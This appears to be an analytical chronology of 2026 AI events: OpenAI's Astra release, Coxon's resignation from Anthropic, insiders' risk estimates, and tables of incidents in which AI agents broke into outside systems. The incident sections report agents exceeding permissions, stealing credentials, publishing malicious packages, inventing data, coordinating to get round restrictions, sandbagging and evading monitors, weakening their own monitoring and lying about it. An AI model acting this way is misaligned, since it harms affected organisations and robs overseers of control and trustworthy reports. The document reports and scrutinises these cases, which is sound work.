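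OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of its oversight. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's technical documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid secret messages in ordinary-looking text.

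OpenAI released Astra despite these findings because it considered the model better behaved than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The evasion had occurred mostly when testers told the model to evade. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools.

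Fewer flags may mean that a model misbehaves less or that it leaves less evidence, and OpenAI had just found that Astra leaves less evidence in its reasoning. Monitors also look at what a model does, so the improvement is probably at least partly real. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the model's documentation, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in all settings, and that readers should consider this absence together with the limits of monitoring.

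OpenAI had delayed Astra's release by an unspecified time to add safeguards. It had also submitted the model to the US government for review under a voluntary arrangement, but Brockman declined to explain how the arrangement worked. A limited group of organisations got access first, partly because OpenAI needed time to add computing capacity for such a large model. Paying ChatGPT users were to follow "in the coming days".

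In his essay, Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that the best models could secure critical systems before other AI attacked them. This is a good reason to give Astra to security teams, but it does not explain the wider release, since the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. Competition may be a better explanation, as Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models that week.

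The summer's pauses did not stop OpenAI from starting work on Astra's successor. According to Nolan, the company told reporters on 8 September that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, ten days after announcing that its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold and six days before the Astra briefing. The new training did not necessarily conflict with that hold, because reinforcement learning is only one stage of training. In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

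### Evidence that AI was speeding up AI research

Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI's internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. The essay did not include those results, but OpenAI released its *Research acceleration* figures the same day, and Anthropic had published comparable ones in June.

| Measure | Company | Earlier | Later |
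|---|---|---|---|
| Share of newly added code written by AI | Anthropic | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code added per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | Anthropic | 1×, 2024 | 8×, second quarter of 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | Anthropic | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| How much faster AI could make a small training program | Anthropic | About 3×, May 2025 | About 52×, April 2026 |
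| Agents' working time per unit of human working time | OpenAI | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |

Most of these figures measure activity, and more activity does not always mean more progress. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey, 130 of its research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, which the company thinks is also too high. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired much more computing power.

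The training-program test is better evidence, because Anthropic gives every new model the same task. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. However, the goal and scoring method are fixed in advance, which suits an AI model very well.

Anthropic has also studied more open-ended work. It gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

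Models are still weak at judging what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models to suggest a better next step. In April its best model beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November. Another copy of Claude judged the choices. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. OpenAI's figures suggest the same weakness. High-level planning made up very little of what its agents produced, and over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

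Anthropic uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain why this holds back the overall pace. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the job would be only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. So the evidence supports a real acceleration, but a much smaller one than the largest numbers suggest. Neither company has shown how much sooner its next model will arrive as a result.

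Bensinger and Seetharaman also mention a warning that AGI could come in three years. It is unclear whose forecast this was. Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar one in May, giving a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both dates fall within three years, but they are for automating AI research, and a system could be very good at that without being able to do most other jobs. By Brockman's looser standard, AGI had arguably already arrived.

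## An Anthropic researcher resigns and colleagues agree with him, 8 to 11 September

On 8 September, five days after the Astra launch, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on its GPT-4o model and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. At both companies he researched pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, and he was not speaking as a member of a safety team. No single breakthrough made him leave, but he told TIME it had become clear to him that "things are speeding up" and that "they're not under control" (Booth, 2026, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*).

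### Coxon's case against the race

South First's *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (2026) reproduces most of his posts. He expected AI systems to soon outdo people at hacking and research, and to be able to "acquire real power and resources". He then asked why people who fear such systems would build them. He wrote that many OpenAI staff had not grasped the stakes for civilisation. Anthropic staff understood them well, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

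Coxon had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. After a few months there, he decided that he could not trust any company to build AI that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported in *“Gambling with our lives”* (2026). He called entering the last stage of the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat. In his view, anyone who tries to solve alignment at top speed needs "extraordinary confidence" that no better course exists.

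An example of the race came on the day he resigned, when OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on the problem with Anthropic, said that OpenAI had sent its first prompt only days before, after hearing about his progress. If that is right, OpenAI committed an enormous amount of computing power to the problem within days of learning that a rival was getting close.

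Coxon proposes an agreement as the remedy, so he seems to accept that one company stopping alone would not end the race. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more likely, but he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race. Preventing one might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In a WIRED interview, summarised in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), he suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, and that international agreements could follow. Anthropic told WIRED that it, too, favoured legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate. Coxon and his former employer therefore wanted much the same thing, but they disagreed about what a company may do until there is an agreement. Amodei agreed with part of Coxon's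 criticism a few days later.

He worried about what Anthropic would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". He had noticed what he called "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China among those who wanted to push ahead. He told WIRED that he did not believe Anthropic was cutting corners, and that it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors.

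This is hard to reconcile with his opening claim that neither company is acting responsibly, unless he means that joining the race at all is irresponsible. In that case, a lab can follow all its own procedures and still be taking a reckless gamble.

This reading fits the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, which gave Anthropic a C+ overall, the highest grade of any company, and OpenAI a C. Both companies got a D+ for existential safety, the category closest to Coxon's concern. The index covered evidence only up to 3 June, before the summer's incidents came to light.

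Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay six before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Leaving probably cost him a lot of money, since the company might be worth $2 trillion at its share offering, and this counters the suspicion that he was talking up Anthropic's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest there. It is unclear how that would influence him, because a slowdown could hurt OpenAI, while damage to Anthropic's reputation could help it.

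### "By the end of the decade" or "within a decade"

News reports disagree about the date Coxon gave. His post said that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", which means by the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts. Reuters wrote that the danger could come within a decade. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) also uses the longer period in its headline, although the article quotes the post correctly. Hubinger's reply gave the longer period, and journalists may have merged the two statements. "By 2030" is a fair paraphrase of Coxon, but "within a decade" adds six years or more.

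The post was also a claim about what other people believe could happen. It gave no probability and did not predict extinction by that date. In interviews, Coxon himself gave dates for an earlier step, recursive self-improvement. i24NEWS quotes him as seeing a "very real possibility" that it would begin "next year, or the year after", so in 2027 or 2028. He said current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to the point of extinction. According to Gonzales, colleagues had described the next year or two to him as "crunch time for humanity".

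### Serving staff back him

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied the same evening. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* dates the reply to Tuesday 8 September. Stanciuc dates it to Wednesday 9 September, probably because it was already past midnight in Europe. "Jacob is correct here," Hubinger wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" get one.

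Megyn Kelly's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) reports that he considered the risk from today's public models low. Like Coxon, he worried instead about recursive self-improvement.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that more senior employees worry more. He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan reports that Marks described the available techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", which falls well short of reliable alignment. Joe Benton, a third Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

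Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the company's board and safety committee on 9 September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as expecting people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die".

### What a 10% chance means

Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement. He did not derive it from a measurement or publish a model behind it. Some arithmetic makes it easier to grasp. Suppose the danger were the same every year, and call the yearly probability *r*. Humanity then survives ten years with probability (1 − *r*)^10. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives

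*r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05% a year. That is roughly the chance that a sixty-year-old American dies within a year from any cause, except that here everyone would die at once.

Hubinger cannot have meant a constant rate, because he thinks today's models pose little risk. If there were no risk in the first three years, the risk in the other seven would have to be about 1.5% a year to reach the same total. If he expects most of the danger to come during a short burst of self-improvement, the annual risk during that burst would be higher still.

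Other well-known estimates are close to his, but they are for different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has said 10 to 20%; Axios describes this as the chance of extinction and Lichtenberg as the chance of catastrophe. Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. In 2025, Amodei spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people survive.

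Surveys allow a better comparison if one accounts for how the questions were worded. In 2022, AI Impacts, a research group that polls machine learning researchers, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause. Nolan calls the 10% figure close to Hubinger's, but the resemblance is misleading because the survey set no deadline and counted outcomes short of extinction.

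AI Impacts ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers in 2023, which Grace and colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The medians were again 5% and 10%, and a version of the question limited to the next 100 years also had a median of 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament in 2022 in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The participants included superforecasters, who are people with strong records of predicting world events.

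| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Extinction or similar loss of power | None | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2022, asked about loss of control | Extinction or similar loss of power | None | 10% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | 100 years | 5% (median) |
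| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

Spread evenly, 5% over 100 years is about 0.5% per decade. Hubinger's estimate is about twenty times higher, and it covers a narrower outcome, so he is far more pessimistic about the near future than the typical researcher was in 2023. Researchers might well answer differently now that AI agents have broken into servers.

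In the surveys, the median estimate was higher for extinction through losing control of AI than for extinction from AI by any cause, even though the second includes the first and so cannot be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, but a gap that large suggests that wording matters a good deal and that few respondents had a settled number in mind.

### Insiders' estimates as evidence

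There are decent reasons to listen to Hubinger and Marks. They see models before the public does, and their job is to work out how to align them. They also had something to lose. Admitting that the company has no plan for its central problem would be an odd way to appeal to investors weeks before a share offering, which makes the critics' suspicion of fear marketing less plausible. The low estimates of 2022 are also open to some doubt, because both groups in the tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

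On the other hand, people who believe that AI could become immensely powerful are more likely to join Anthropic, and perhaps to rise there. This could explain Marks's observation that senior staff worry more, although the reason may also be that they know more. Three colleagues who work together and read the same arguments also don't form their opinions independently. Insiders have been wrong before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

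Such a forecast also requires more than knowing how to train a model. The forecaster has to judge whether a superintelligent system would want to harm people, whether it could, and whether governments or other AI systems would stop it. Nobody has a track record of predicting events like these. Axios points out that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty". Someone who uses the number that way might have said 3% or 30% on another day.

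Hubinger's statement that there is no plan deserves more weight than his estimate of the risk, because he leads the team that would be working on such a plan and can observe whether one exists. Marks's remark about methods that merely nudge models supports him. Even someone who puts the risk at 1% could be alarmed that a company is racing to build something it does not know how to control.

### Why this resignation spread

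By 9 September Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views on X. Jan Leike's resignation post of May 2024 got 6.1 million, although Leike was far more senior than Coxon and made a similar complaint. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about a million views in two days. The Associated Press wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can account for several.

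Coxon attributed it to timing, citing the recent cases of AI agents escaping from their test environments. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both described real models that ignored their instructions, something readers in 2024 had to imagine. Lichtenberg adds that the public had turned against the industry. Polls showed opposition to data centres becoming a majority view in February and March 2026, and a later Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 77% of respondents were worried about rising electricity rates. People who dislike data centres because of their power bills do not necessarily fear extinction, but they may be more willing to believe alarming claims about the companies that build them.

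Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the staff letter came out in late July, after the Hugging Face attack and the change in public mood, and caused much less of a stir. That letter was cautiously worded, describing a better future as "not guaranteed". Coxon wrote that AI could "kill us all", and a serving head of alignment science then agreed with him and gave a numerical estimate of the risk. Sharma's letter had been harder to summarise. He did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, and in *Why I Left Anthropic* he wrote of exploring a poetry degree and closed with a favourite poem. Coxon had also given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, so the newspaper had the story ready.

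Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so more of them repeat it. An arbitrary event, such as an early share by a popular account, can set one off. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he is right, but it did matter politically. Within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and the heads of the AI companies had to answer a question that had mostly been discussed within their industry.

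## More break-ins come to light, 9 to 16 September

Coxon attributed the reach of his posts to recent cases of AI agents escaping from their tests, and more such cases became public in the week after he resigned. On 9 September, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) added at least a dozen sites to those already known. Within a week, Anthropic's fourth case, six reports from OpenAI and the link between OpenAI and the RubyGems attack also became public. The table lists the main incidents up to mid-October, except the Hugging Face attack and the related break-in at OpenAI's own research computers. It omits some of the 19 cases that OpenAI had published by 16 October.

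| Company | Date of event | Made public | Revealed by | What the agents affected | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026 | By 10 September | Anthropic | Outside organisations' systems | Unauthorised access |
| Anthropic | April 2026 or later | 30 July | Anthropic | A company that shared its name with a test's fictional target | Stolen credentials and user data, deleted records |
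| Anthropic | April 2026 or later | 30 July | Anthropic | PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and 15 systems that installed a package | Stolen credentials, entry to a security company's database |
| Anthropic | April 2026 or later | 30 July | Anthropic | One company's web application | Unauthorised access |
| Anthropic | By August 2026 | 4 August | Britain's AI Security Institute | The live internet, during one of the institute's tests | Unauthorised actions |
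| OpenAI | May and June 2026 | 4 September | Outside researchers, Reuters | DseWiki, a disused German wiki for programmers | About 17,000 unwanted posts |
| OpenAI, according to outside researchers | 5 May to 18 June 2026 | Attack on 12 May, link to OpenAI by 12 September | RubyGems' security team, then outside researchers | RubyGems and the documentation site RubyDoc | Over 2,000 junk packages, no new sign-ups for about four days |
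| OpenAI | Unclear | 9 September | Outside researchers | At least 12 more websites | Unclear |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | By November | Press reports | An Australian Medicare data portal | Minor, according to the prime minister |
| OpenAI (six cases) | October 2025 onwards | 16 September | OpenAI | Mostly its own training runs and tests | Invented data, files put on public websites |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | By 16 October | OpenAI | A government statistics website | Unauthorised download of 24 years of hospital bed data |
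| OpenAI | June 2026 | By 16 October | OpenAI | An organisation's live internal systems | Unauthorised changes |
| OpenAI | 26 June 2026 | By 16 October | OpenAI | A cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided | An unauthorised payment |
| OpenAI | 6 October 2026 | By 16 October | OpenAI | The results of an evaluation | An attempt to file fraudulent reports |

### Two cases that outsiders traced to OpenAI

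DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the ten years before OpenAI's agents began using it in May. The agents had a timed task that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to ask each other for answers, pool results and discuss ways around their restrictions. When the administrator began deleting the pages in June, one agent made a backup that it expected to survive longer, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that four researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The researchers also found visits from internet addresses associated with OpenAI, and OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

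Three of the four researchers then linked OpenAI to the attack on RubyGems. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) dates the first package to 5 May and the main flood of more than 2,000 to 11 and 12 May. Another 83 followed on 18 June. The agents also ran their own code on RubyDoc's servers. Some of them tried to steal access keys through a flaw that stayed open for over two more months. Willison notes that nobody has established whether they succeeded.

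The June packages fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. To fake this overlap, an impostor would have had to know in June about a swarm that the press first reported in September. The overlap is much stronger evidence of the packages' origin than their names are, since anyone could have put "oai" in the name of a package.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic began checking its own tests after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in July. All three incidents happened in tests built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which Claude had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company. Claude was told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

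In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour. Anthropic believes that the 15 systems that installed it all belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of these systems to enter that company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

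In July, Anthropic said these incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had treated the internet as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It added that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of the company's records, which the July account had left out.

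The new explanation rests partly on experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the system was real in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned the real package store only when the replay included an explicit statement that it was on the public internet.

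Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Momentum seems to be part of the cause. When researchers reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic also thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been correctly configured to block internet access.

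That excuse is not available for the case that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. OpenAI later wrote that two of 19 events identified in the institute's testing involved its own GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved models from another lab. (These 19 events are unrelated to the 19 cases that OpenAI had published by October.)

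### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search had missed an incident. In July the company used an AI agent to search 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, its staff found more runs with internet access. In one of these, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not studied this case as closely as the other three, but does not consider it more severe.

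The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. They came from its hacking tests, many of its other evaluations, its reinforcement learning environments and the logs of subagents, which are agents that do part of another agent's work. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

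Anthropic reported "no evidence of coordination" in the four incidents, which consist of seven runs, each by a single copy of Claude. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic Answers an Extinction Warning By Checking 481 Million Transcripts*, mistakenly reported this as a finding of the whole scan. But Anthropic had selected transcripts for signs of internet access, and agents can coordinate without it, as OpenAI's did on an internal message board. The initial scan would have discarded such a conversation unless it contained something like an outside address.

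The search could also have missed break-ins. Claude did the reviewing, and Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small test. A search with a 70% chance of catching any one incident, independently of the others, would still catch all four about a quarter of the time (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24). The result is therefore good evidence against dozens of similar break-ins in these transcripts, but it can't rule out a few.

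Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI did not allow in its investigation of the July attack.

### OpenAI's published cases

Most of the six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September were not attacks, although Bensinger and Seetharaman counted all six among the "attacks" by AI agents. Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) judged that none seemed as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

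In the case closest to a break-in, a model was asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. It used exposed credentials without authorisation, still couldn't find the figures and made them up. Another model worked out an answer, then uploaded a file to a public website so that it would have a source to cite. During training, Sol left itself notes about hiding mistakes, and an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote notes telling itself to ignore its developers. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI found 27 such notes by the Astra model.

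The remaining two cases involved groups of agents. In one, agents in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board. In the other, agents shared a workbook with each other by putting it on public websites, although their instructions were to use only local files.

The list had grown to 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Some of the additions were more serious. OpenAI rated two of the four cases published that week as critical. In one, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded hospital data. In the other, a model changed an organisation's internal systems. In a third case, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct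 despite how it had got the data. Training on such grades could teach a model to bypass access controls again.

OpenAI did not say which government's website it was. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", although its direct effects were minor. The Medicare incident and the one involving the unnamed government's website may be the same event, in which case the table counts it twice.

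On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. When California sued in mid-November, it counted 27 incidents that OpenAI had made public.

These totals depend heavily on how much each company looks for and publishes. An earlier catalogue, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, took 21 cases from Anthropic's documentation of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more, so the gap doesn't show that its agents behaved worse. The absence of Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from the table is weak evidence that their agents behave better.

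### Disobeying, cooperating and hiding

Reuters described swarms of agents "colluding, breaching computer systems and evading safeguards", as if the same agents did all three. OpenAI's reporting framework treats unauthorised action, unapproved coordination and attempts to evade oversight as separate problems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The incidents support some of Reuters' three claims much more strongly than others.

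| Incident | Agents exceeded what people had allowed | Agents cooperated | Agents hid or misrepresented something |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| RubyGems | Yes | Probably | Not shown |
| Anthropic's four test incidents | Yes | No | No, according to Anthropic |
| Astra model's notes about ignoring its developers | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Sol's notes about hiding mistakes | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
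| Invented county earnings | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| File uploaded to serve as a source | Yes | Not shown | Yes |
| Message board in the software store | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Workbook shared on public websites | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Hospital data, internal systems, cryptocurrency wallet | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Fraudulent evaluation reports | Yes | Not shown | Yes, attempted |
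| Weakened monitoring | Yes | Not shown | Yes, in one of two cases |

There is overwhelming evidence that agents exceeded their permissions, though they did not always break an explicit rule. For example, Anthropic's instructions never said where Claude was allowed to look for the hidden data. Cooperation between agents is well documented in a few cases, all of them OpenAI's. The RubyGems agents behaved alike and probably belonged to one swarm, but that alone does not prove they exchanged messages.

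The clearest evidence of hiding is in Sol's notes, which included the instruction "Be transparent only if asked". An invented figure is less clear evidence, because chatbots also make things up when they have nothing to hide. The RubyGems agents don't seem to have tried to hide, since hundreds of their packages had "oai" in the name and one agent labelled its own code "malicious".

Replays of the Mythos 5 incident slightly qualify Anthropic's statement that Claude never tried to conceal its actions. Researchers interrupted the replays to ask the model about real-world harm. It acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when they described its answer as a private note. Anthropic considers the effect modest.

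None of these incidents clearly involves agents that both cooperated and hid what they were doing. The Hugging Face attack comes closer, because those agents worked together to fool an automatic scorer. Agents that worked together to deceive their human overseers would be far more dangerous, but no published case shows this.

### Who knew, and when

In many cases the company itself did not know about the break-in at first. Three of the four OpenAI cases published in mid-October happened in June, but OpenAI learned of them only in August or September. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. It found the other three on 24 July, then told the affected organisations within three days and the public within six. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

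Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the German wiki incident for weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported, but the company confirmed it only after the story appeared. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says the company explained its silence by calling the misbehaviour "similar to the ones we'd shared". This is a poor reason, because people were trying to find out after the Hugging Face attack whether that behaviour was a fluke, and a second case is evidence that it was not.

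By about the end of July, OpenAI had found further escapes during its review, according to a Reuters report relayed in CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. The researchers who traced the RubyGems attack said OpenAI had never told the registry it was responsible. Willison thought that OpenAI either still could not find the attack in its own logs or had found it and kept quiet, and he considered both explanations bad.

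The law did little to make the companies disclose the break-ins. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office rather than to the public or the victims. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in these cases. The act also covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

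OpenAI's new framework is voluntary. Any employee can report a suspected case, and can appeal to senior leaders if others decide against publishing it. OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties go on a slower track with no such deadline. This is legitimate, since publishing a flaw before its owner has repaired it could invite more attacks. But the firm deadlines therefore mostly cover incidents inside OpenAI, and a case like RubyGems could take much longer. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the process "a step in the right direction" in ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior and vows to track it more closely* (2026), but noted that it remained internal.

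A deadline also can't help with an incident that nobody has noticed. Wider monitoring is more useful for that, and by October OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

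## Amodei's plan for slowing AI development, 12 September

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei, the chief executive of Coxon's former company, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of about 3,800 words, on his own website. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The staff letter, which he had signed in July, had asked only for the means to slow down, but he now wanted to use them. He was not proposing to stop training models, and he still expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

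Amodei's position had changed quickly. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared AI models to aircraft. It proposed that qualified outsiders test every large model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei thought AI might need much stricter rules, perhaps fairly soon, but advised against going further than the dangers already visible justified.

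### Why slow down now

Amodei gave two reasons for going further. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He added that this, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had shown how much sooner new models arrive as a result, so readers mostly have to take his word that the acceleration was drastic.

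The second reason was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. METR's findings, which he linked to, are less clear-cut, since most of the agents that took such risks thought they had little left to lose. But his main argument does not depend on how devoted they were. The attack did little economic damage, but he thought a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

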